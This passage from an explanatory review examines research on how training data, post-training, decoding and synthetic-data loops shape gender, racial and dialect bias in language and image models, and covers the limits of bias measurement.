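The bias scores also rose along with the models' ability to predict the last word of a passage. This is weaker evidence of a link, since any two quantities that climb early in training and then level off will correlate. But *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* reports a similar pattern across 16 finished models. Those that had learned more about how people write had generally also learned more of people's stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and bias.

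### Ten random seeds and 25 datasets

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it processes its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that were trained on the same text and differed only in their seeds. The copies' overall scores were close, between 48.8 and 52.8 per cent on CrowS-Pairs and between 56.6 and 59.5 per cent on StereoSet, but their scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

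CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so the spread comes to 14 pairs. Gender has 320 pairs, and its scores varied by only 4.4 points. The score also ignores how strong each preference is. If a model assigns two sentences almost equal probability, a tiny change in its weights can flip the result, and that flip counts as much as the reversal of a strong prejudice. When a developer trains one model and publishes its score for physical appearance, the result therefore depends to a considerable extent on chance. Choosing a lucky seed would not remove bias either, since the copy closest to 50 per cent on CrowS-Pairs scored 57.9 on StereoSet, slightly below the average of the ten.

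The team also compared 25 models of a billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe. Some recipes changed the web corpus, some left out one source, and others applied stricter filters or mixed two corpora. When the makers of these models mixed DCLM with Dolma, an open collection of web pages and other text, adding more of one corpus did not move the score steadily in one direction. A steady shift would be expected if one corpus were simply more biased than the other.

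| Share of DCLM in the mixture | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 60.97 |
| 25 per cent | 61.82 |
| 50 per cent | 61.40 |
| 75 per cent | 63.49 |
| 100 per cent | 61.92 |

Filtering had equally inconsistent effects. Keeping only the top tenth of pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. C4, despite its blocklist, scored 58.2 per cent on CrowS-Pairs, a point above the average across recipes.

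Many of these differences may be noise, because each score has a margin of error of over two points and the team tested one training run per recipe. When a classifier selected the most educational 3 per cent of DCLM's pages, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0 per cent. That drop is less likely to be noise, because it is larger than the range of scores across the ten seeds. The same selection lowered the StereoSet score by only two points.

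Training data may still matter. All 25 recipes draw heavily on English text from the web, and the pages about nurses probably use much the same pronouns in each. A new recipe replaces many of the pages a model learns from, but may leave the associations in them almost unchanged. Researchers have to change the associations themselves to test whether they cause the model's preferences.

### Editing the text and training again

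A model starts with random weights, so whatever it links with nurses must come from its training text in some way. The correlation with PMI doesn't show which features of the text are responsible. Pages where "she" appears near "nurse" may also describe nurses as gentle or mention their husbands, and a model could learn to link "nurse" with "she" from any of these.

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two language models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They measured the models' politics with a questionnaire of 62 statements. Left-wing text generally moved a model to the left, and right-wing text moved it to the right. The largest shift came after RoBERTa was trained on left-wing Reddit posts, when its score went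 from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most of the shifts were small, and longer training on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

The team then built hate-speech detectors from versions of RoBERTa. On hate speech against Black people, the detector based on left-wing news scored 89.9 and the one based on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the detector based on right-wing Reddit posts scored 86.9 and the one based on left-wing Reddit posts scored 85.1. Misinformation detectors were similarly stricter with outlets from the opposite political side. The differences in hate-speech scores are small, but the team had removed likely hate speech from the extra training text, so ordinary partisan writing was enough to produce them.

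Feng and colleagues showed that changing the training text changes the model, but left-wing and right-wing pages differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as opinion. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a much narrower change. They returned two Olmo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters, to an early checkpoint, edited the text that came next and repeated that stretch of training. Where a document mentioned a profession that the model stereotyped, they switched the pronouns to the other gender. They left the rest of the text and its order unchanged.

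The models read sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and had to identify which person the pronoun referred to. Bias was measured as the gap in accuracy between sentences whose pronouns fit the stereotype of the profession and sentences whose pronouns went against it. After training on edited text, both models showed a smaller gap, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. Pronouns near the names of professions in the training text are therefore a cause of this bias. The smaller model trained on edited text for only 500 steps and the larger for 150, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement would last if training returned to unedited text.

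Nadkarni and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on facts and found that co-occurrence leaves much of the learning unexplained. They removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from the stretch of text just before the point where the model would normally have learned it. The models learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The models may have drawn on earlier text or pieced together links across several documents. The learning stopped completely only when the team removed every document that mentioned either half, which meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the text.

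The same is probably true of stereotypes. If so, a developer who corrected every pronoun near the word "nurse" would weaken the association without eliminating it.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, the study of small models that also tested removing toxic sentences, extends the evidence to complete training runs. Its researchers trained a model from scratch on 100 million words, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. They then added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. Because this made the corpus 59 per cent larger, they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The gender-balanced corpus clearly lowered the model's bias score, while random duplication lowered it only slightly. Results were similar across four random seeds.

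When the same team had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, the bias score fell less than when they deleted those sentences. They suggest the rewriting model may have added its own biases to the corpus.

These experiments are strong evidence that training data causes bias in models, but they are a much weaker guide to how large an effect any particular text has. The BabyLM models learned by filling in missing words, from a corpus tens of thousands of times smaller than a modern one, so a developer cannot assume that the same edit would have the same effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

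### Swapping the later training

If a model's preference comes from pretraining, it should persist when the developer changes the post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with two base models, Olmo (seven billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion), and the set of example instructions and answers that goes with each. They trained each model three times on its own set and three times on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In the framing effect, for instance, a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Stereotyping is one of the 32, but most have nothing to do with social groups.

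The team treated each model's 32 scores as a profile and compared the profiles using a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still low, and the groups overlapped considerably.

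Later training did change individual scores a great deal. One measure tests whether a model's prior beliefs distort its judgment of a logical argument. Training on their original instruction data moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and Olmo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of T5 still scored positive and most versions of Olmo still scored negative. Neither base model had shown much of this bias, so pretraining seems to have determined how each would respond to instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues call this hidden tendency a latent bias, which they can infer but not measure directly.

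T5 and Olmo also differ in design and size, so the experiment cannot show that their pretraining text alone caused the tendency. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike in design. That makes pretraining text a more plausible explanation, but testing it directly would require pretraining the same model on different corpora, which the team judged too expensive.

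Yahia and colleagues looked inside models for traces of the same persistence, using a method called activation patching. They first run a test sentence through the model normally. Then they add random noise to the numbers that represent its subject, for example "Italy", which weakens the model's preference between "lazy" and "diligent". In a third run they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run, to see how much of the preference returns:

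recovery = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

If the preference measures 0.10 in the normal run, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after the repair, the noise removed 0.08 and the repair restored 0.06 of it, a recovery of 75 per cent. A high recovery means that the restored state carries much of the information behind the preference.

The team then copied states from post-trained models into their base models, and the other way round, using small versions of Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The recovery was about the same as with a model's own states and occurred at similar places in the network. This suggests that both versions represent the stereotype in the same way. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and inconsistently. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1 per cent in Olmo 2 and 9.7 per cent in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

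The states are so interchangeable partly because post-training hardly altered these models. The typical similarity between the weights before and after was 0.995 for Olmo 2, 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 and 0.987 for Llama 3.2, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Larger changes to the weights might change the representations too. The patched models all had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in any part of the study had 13 billion. Commercial models can be far larger and go through much more post-training.

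Sentence-pair tests also differ greatly from ordinary use, because they make a model choose between two prewritten sentences instead of writing its own answer to a user's question. Yahia and colleagues tried a more natural test with multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models tended to favour a particular answer letter whatever the question, which could hide their biases. Earlier research cited in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found only a limited correlation between sentence-based scores and bias in practical tasks. A model's score on sentence pairs can therefore stay stable while what it writes changes. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) found in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that post-training changed how often Olmo 3 made the characters in its stories women.

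## When a model is more skewed than its data, and what later training changes

A model that learned the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and wrote by drawing words at those frequencies, would be exactly as skewed as that text. Amplification is any skew beyond that level. To measure it, researchers need a number they can calculate the same way for the training text and the model's outputs.

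One such number is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Suppose a corpus mentions a job with female words 30 per cent of the time and with male words 70 per cent of the time. Its distance from an even split is

½ × (|0.30 − 0.50| + |0.70 − 0.50|) = 0.20

With two categories, this distance is the gap between the female share and one half. Amplification is the distance for the outputs minus the distance for the corpus.

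A model can learn the 30 per cent exactly and still write about women far less often than that, depending on how software picks words from the model's probabilities. The software can draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, or always take the most likely word. A setting called temperature allows anything in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, 0.30 becomes 0.179 and 0.70 becomes 0.601, so the female share is 0.179 / (0.179 + 0.601), or about 23 per cent.

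| How the software picks the word | Female outputs | Distance from an even split | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | 30 per cent | 0.20 | 0 |
| At temperature 0.7 | 23 per cent | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Always the likelier word | 0 per cent | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Developers who want accuracy have a reason to favour the likelier answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine software that labels photographs of women who are either doctors or nurses. Nurses are twice as common, and the pictures contain nothing to distinguish them from doctors. Labelling every woman a nurse is right 67 per cent of the time. Labelling a random two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors keeps the proportions correct but is right only 56 per cent of the time.

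Measuring bias as total variation distance from an even split has two limitations. The distance ignores direction, so if a job is 30 per cent female in the data and 70 per cent female in the model's output, both score 0.20 and the measure shows no amplification, although the model has reversed the stereotype. The measure also treats an even split as neutral, so a model that accurately described a workforce of four men to every woman would score 0.30.

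### Comparing outputs with the corpus

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, applied this measure to an early seven-billion-parameter Olmo model and its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted gendered words in sentences that named the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" leaned furthest towards women, at 84.8 per cent. Overall, Dolma showed fewer women in these jobs than US labour statistics do.

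The team then had three versions of the model write about each occupation from 23 prompts, such as "On a typical day, the engineer ...". They used four decoding settings (rules for picking words) and collected 50 texts for every combination, more than 3 million in total. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the base model, the version without post-training. For a job that leans male, those distances correspond to female shares of 25 and 15 per cent.

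The decoding setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the female share. This is consistent with the worked example, in which temperature made a clear difference, because occupations differ so much from one another that a real effect can still explain little of the total variation. Suppose female shares vary across occupations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one setting in four lowers every share by seven points. The settings would then explain only about 2 per cent of the variation.

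Temperature cannot be the whole cause, though, because the base model's outputs were more skewed than Dolma under every setting, including plain sampling, which should add no skew. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION pictures and captions, produced images more skewed by gender than its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used software to judge the apparent gender of the people in these images and in 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures.

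But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics in the training data and only 30 per cent of male ones. The prompts never stated gender, so the fairer comparison is with captions that leave it out. Among training pictures of engineers, women appeared in 40 per cent of those whose captions stated a gender, 10 per cent of those whose captions did not, and 25 per cent overall. A generator that makes 10 per cent of its engineers women therefore matches the pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt, although it looks more skewed than the training data as a whole.

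Another difference was that captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or a sports body, while the generator produced images of heads of state. As the team matched the captions and prompts more closely, the apparent amplification shrank.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
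| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of the reused captions contain "woman" or "man", and the generator nearly always produces the stated gender. Amplification was 2.05 points for reused captions that do not state gender. Even with both restrictions, amplification depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so some of the amplification remains unexplained.

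Seshadri and colleagues explain the skew differently, but its effect on users is largely the same. Someone who types "engineer" still gets mostly men, whether the generator exaggerated the skew in its data or accurately learned that engineers are usually male when captions don't state their gender. The explanation matters for fixing the skew, because if captions are the cause, a developer could rewrite them to resemble what users type, as the team suggests.

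The same objection applies to the comparison between Dolma and Olmo. Dolma's sentences include phrases like "female engineer", which the prompts avoided. Thaler and colleagues also discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words, or neither, but they do not describe doing this for Dolma. The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 may therefore overstate how much skew the model added. The study does establish well that occupations with a higher female share in Dolma also tended to have a higher female share in the base model's output, whichever prompts and settings the team used.

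### The gender of invented workers

The other two versions of the model had been post-trained, one on example answers only and the other on both example answers and preference judgments between pairs of answers.

| Distance from an even split | Dolma | Base model | After example answers | After preference judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
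| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Post-training brought the model's average skew back to the same level as Dolma's, but it also created new skews. Healthcare support, for example, went from almost even to a split of 87 to 13. Dolma under-represents women, while the final model over-represents them in most occupations. Traditionally male jobs gained the fewest women.

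Some of the change may also come from differences in the prompts. The base model completed unfinished sentences because it could not reliably answer questions, while the post-trained versions answered questions.

Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. In the example answers, 61 per cent of the gendered words near occupations were male, a more even split than in Dolma. In the preference data, the answers that the training rewarded were less lopsided than the ones it discouraged. Both facts help to explain a move towards balance, but neither explains why a model would favour women.

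Gadhia and Hoyle found the same puzzle in Olmo 3 and tracked it through each stage of post-training. They asked the seven-billion-parameter model for stories about invented workers, specifying each worker's occupation and whether they had a degree, but not their gender. The prompts covered 15 occupations, and the model wrote 2,400 stories at each stage. Another model then judged whether each worker was a man or a woman. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on a separate set of stories whose prompts had stated the gender.

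They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the chance that the character is a woman divided by the chance that the character is a man, so a 50 per cent chance gives odds of 1. The last two columns below convert the ratios into percentages for a job where the base model makes the character a woman half the time, and for one where it does so a tenth of the time.

| Latest stage of post-training | Odds ratio against the base model | 95 per cent confidence interval | From 50 per cent | From 10 per cent |
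|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Preference judgments | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76 per cent | 26 per cent |

The odds of a female character were clearly higher after every stage of later training than in the base model. The evidence that the odds kept rising after the training on example answers is much weaker, because the three intervals overlap almost completely.

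The occupational stereotypes remained. Across all the stages, the odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that a model's internal representation of stereotypes survives post-training. Later training can shift most jobs towards women without much changing how the jobs rank relative to each other.

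The example answers do not explain the size of the shift. They contained 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, or odds of about 1.08, far below the ratio of 2.31, and their sentences about the 15 occupations mostly described men. A developer who counted the gendered words in this dataset would not have predicted what the model did after training on it.

The lean towards women began before post-training. For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and Hoyle considered, the Olmo 3 base model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. The older Olmo base model leaned the other way. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so the models may differ less than these results suggest. One possible cause, which neither study tested, is the extra round of training on synthetic questions and answers that Olmo 3 received before post-training.

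Raising the temperature made female characters less common, because the model mostly favored them and a higher temperature makes the probabilities of different outputs more even. In a model that favors male characters, the same change should produce more female characters.

Post-training also changed the content of the stories, which a count of male and female characters would not show. When the prompt stated a gender, stories about men became considerably more varied at every stage. Stories about women started out more varied than those about men, but they lost this advantage because their variety increased only slightly after the example answers and showed no significant gain after the later stages.

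### Overt and covert bias

Anyone reading a story can see whether its engineer is a man, so developers can notice this kind of skew and train against it. Other biases appear only in how a model responds to cues that never name a group.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from research in which people judge a speaker's character from recordings in different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". Tests with unpaired tweets gave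 consistent results. None of the prompts mentioned race.

The team tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but when given text in the dialect, they gave only negative ones. The researchers call the stereotypes in the direct answers overt and those in the responses to dialect covert. The covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since their surveys began in 1933.

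To see what human feedback contributes, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt score rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the covert score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within what chance could produce. Hofmann and colleagues are right that feedback makes the discrepancy worse, but it does so by improving the overt answers. In the other comparison, by size, larger models showed more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice.

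The researchers tested Appalachian English and randomly altered text, and concluded that a general bias against informal or misspelt text could not account for the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "ain't" or an unchanging "be", triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

Dialect also changed the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court works like this, so the percentages are weak evidence about real cases, but they show that the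 associations can affect a model's decision when it has no other information.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that covert prejudice survives because nobody trains against it. Filters and human raters remove openly racist text because people recognise it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Some stages of training may also work against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. These were on average 4 per cent less accurate on text closer to African American English, and often scored it lower. That would add to the effect of the filters that remove the dialect from training data.

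A similar divide appears in tests that do name the groups but ask about them indirectly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did well. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly declined to guess 98 per cent of the time. They then gave it and seven other models a version of the Implicit Association Test. Each model received a mixed list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and had to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

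(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

The bias score is 1 if the model sorts every word by the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if it reverses every pairing. If three-sevenths of Julia's words and six-sevenths of Ben's fit the stereotype, the score is 0.29. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one typical response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

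That extreme-looking response comes from a forced choice, in which a model that only slightly favours one pairing may pick it every time, just as always taking the likelier word reduced a 30 per cent share to zero. A high score therefore shows a consistent lean, which may still be slight. Some of the words are also ambiguous, since "black" and "dark" have gloomy meanings unrelated to people.

Bai and colleagues partly addressed this worry by also testing decisions. They had models invent two people and divide tasks between them. For example, GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. The models' choices disadvantaged the stereotyped group on most of the 21 topics, though the bias was weaker than in the word associations. The models refused about a fifth of the tasks.

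### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models that companies have since replaced. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) repeated the dialect comparison between January and March 2026 on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, and each pair had the same content in two dialects. The table shows how much more often, on average, the models said yes to the version in African American English.

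| Question | Difference in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The largest difference is the easiest to defend, because many employers do treat the dialect as unprofessional and a model might be reflecting that convention. Törnberg replies that African American English follows its own consistent rules, so nothing in the language justifies the penalty. Convention cannot excuse rating a speaker as less intelligent, or the same message as more toxic, when it is written in the dialect. The experiment created its texts by systematically applying a list of dialect features, so everyday writing with fewer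 of those features might produce smaller gaps.

Törnberg also tested names, and the hiring bias went the other way. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names and identical biographies, by 3.1 percentage points for Black names and 7.6 for Arab names. Other judgments about the same names still followed stereotypes. For instance, 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the comparison that auditors run most often. The results fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because Törnberg could not see how the companies trained their models.

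Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets separately, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they rated both versions of a tweet together, the gap widened, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Testing one text at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks people against each other.

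Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues' overt test asked about African Americans without including any dialect text, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added a label. The label increased bias mainly when models were given both versions of a tweet together. When models rated tweets separately, the label reduced bias in two of the three models.

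The team then tried to train the bias out by teaching a model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. A lack of suitable training examples may therefore be part of why covert bias survives, but supplying them does not reliably remove it.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce implicit social bias in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models the word-sorting test on 15 stereotypes and had them either answer at once or work through intermediate steps first.

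| Model family | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT figures compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude figures come from one model with reasoning switched off and on. The improvement was largest for the link between race and guilt. There was no improvement for skin tone, where the words also have other meanings.

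Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but usually appears near bad things, and models link it with unpleasant words. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. The most likely explanation is that some models can recognise a stereotype when they reason and avoid acting on it, but the association remains. This still protects users when the model recognises the stereotype. Recognition may work less well for dialect, because nothing in the prompt obviously concerns race.

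A model's link between a way of speaking and a group may also reflect accurate information about who speaks that way. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studied a street variety of Dutch that arose among migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Antilles. Models linked its vocabulary with people from migrant backgrounds, as Dutch participants did, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. A model with more accurate information about Dutch should make this link, so a high score on this test need not mean prejudice. If the model also rated the speakers as less capable, as models did in the American studies, that would be evidence of prejudice.

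### Training on machine-written text

Models now write some of the web pages that later models learn from, so if each model slightly exaggerates the skew in its data, the exaggeration could build up. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when this would happen.

Suppose each training run adds at most δ to the skew of its data. In every round, people add *m* new examples to the web and the latest model adds *k*. Let *E* be the extra skew of the corpus, compared with purely human data, once it has stopped changing. Machine-written examples make up *k* / (*m* + *k*) of the new material, and their extra skew is *E* + δ, so

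*E* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (*E* + δ)

Solving this gives *E* = (*k* / *m*) × δ. The model adds its own δ on top, which brings its extra skew to

*E* + δ = (*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the skew never exceeds this level after any number of rounds. If δ is two percentage points and people write half of the new material, the limit is four points. If they write a tenth of it, the limit is 20 points, and if they write none, there is no limit. How the model picks words matters as much as the mixture. A model that samples in proportion to its probabilities can have a δ close to zero, while one that always picks the more likely answer may have a δ too large for the limit to be useful. In their text experiments, toxicity and repetition stayed much more stable when the model sampled than when it searched for the most probable sentence.

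The proof assumes that people keep writing as they did before. If they start to copy the style and assumptions of the chatbots they use, the human examples will no longer return the corpus to its original state.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested something close to the worst case. They trained a small model (half a billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies. The model then rewrote the biographies, keeping the first 30 tokens of each, and trained on the results. They repeated this five times, discarding the old text each time.

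| Round | Social bias score (SOFA) | Gap between men and women in identifying occupations | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 0.51 | 13.2 | 42.1 per cent |
| 1 | 0.65 | 15.8 | 42.0 per cent |
| 3 | 0.83 | 15.9 | 35.5 per cent |
| 5 | 1.02 | 19.4 | 32.1 per cent |

Researchers already knew that repeatedly training a model on its own output makes its writing worse, a problem they call model collapse. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse appear, so a developer might miss it. The first round of training supports this, since both bias measures rose while general knowledge barely changed. But by the third round, general knowledge had fallen by more than six points, which a developer would notice. Throughout, the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, which was its own output.

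Whether bias grows steadily also depends on the measure and the method. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped choices was lower after five rounds than before the first. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the occupation gap rose for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), which followed a two-billion-parameter model through three generations of synthetic data, reports that gender bias tended towards a particular level regardless of where it started.

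Developers rarely throw away all their old text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves for simple linear models that errors grow without limit if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stay below a fixed level if the output is added to that data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, points out that the human share of a growing collection can shrink towards zero without causing collapse, as long as the original data stay in it. Both papers are about prediction errors, and a model can predict well while being unfair to a group. But keeping old human text should also slow the growth of bias, because that text keeps pulling the model towards the original proportions.

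The web is closer to the second case, since crawlers add new pages to archives that still hold the old ones. A developer can control how much synthetic text it adds to a corpus, but it cannot easily tell how many scraped pages were written by a model. Most model-written pages come from finished products, which have been through post-training. If these products write like the later versions of Olmo 3, they will add many stories about women doctors and very few about women carpenters, and the next corpus may differ from the human one in ways that none of these experiments has tested.

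## From skewed outputs to unequal treatment

An image generator that shows every engineer as a man may discourage girls from the profession without denying any particular woman a job. Researchers call this representational harm, harm from demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. Allocative harm means giving a group fewer jobs, loans, services or other goods. A hiring tool that ranks women engineers below equally qualified men causes allocative harm, even if it writes nothing offensive.

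Representational harm matters even when no job is at stake. In Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes how it harms women to see their lives portrayed with "a story arc that drops off in their 30s or 40s". Critics of AI often go further, arguing that skewed web data makes AI tools discriminate. That argument has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

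| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The data are skewed | A count in the training corpus, set against population statistics or another stated standard |
| The model learns the skew | The same association in the model, and ideally a change in the model when researchers change the data |
| The skew affects a decision | Matched cases that differ only in the group, in a task like the one real users set |
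| Someone acts on the decision | Records of how often employers, lenders or doctors follow the tool's advice |
| The group loses by it | Outcomes for real people, compared with what would have happened without the tool |

The experiments on edited pronouns and gender-balanced text support the claim that models learn skew from their data. The later premises are harder to test because the evidence is in the files of companies that use the tools.

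### Women's ages online and at work

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) follows a single skew through more of this chain than most studies do. It focuses on the ages of women and men because age can be checked against records, unlike whether a group is "warm" or "competent".

The team began with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. To collect the largest part of this set, they searched Google for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid 6,392 people to judge the sex and age group of the faces. The women looked younger than the men. For celebrities, the team calculated true ages from their birth dates and the dates of the photographs. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in IMDb pictures and 3.3 years younger in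 Wikipedia pictures.

The American workforce has no such systematic gap. In 2023, the share of women in an occupation had almost no correlation with the median age of its workers (−0.046 across 594 occupations). Comparing the ages of men and women within each occupation would be better evidence, but the census publishes ages by sex only for five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year the team examined, while in Google's pictures they were younger.

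The celebrity pictures, however, may be accurate if film studios prefer young actresses. In that case, the national workforce is the wrong standard for judging whether the pictures are distorted.

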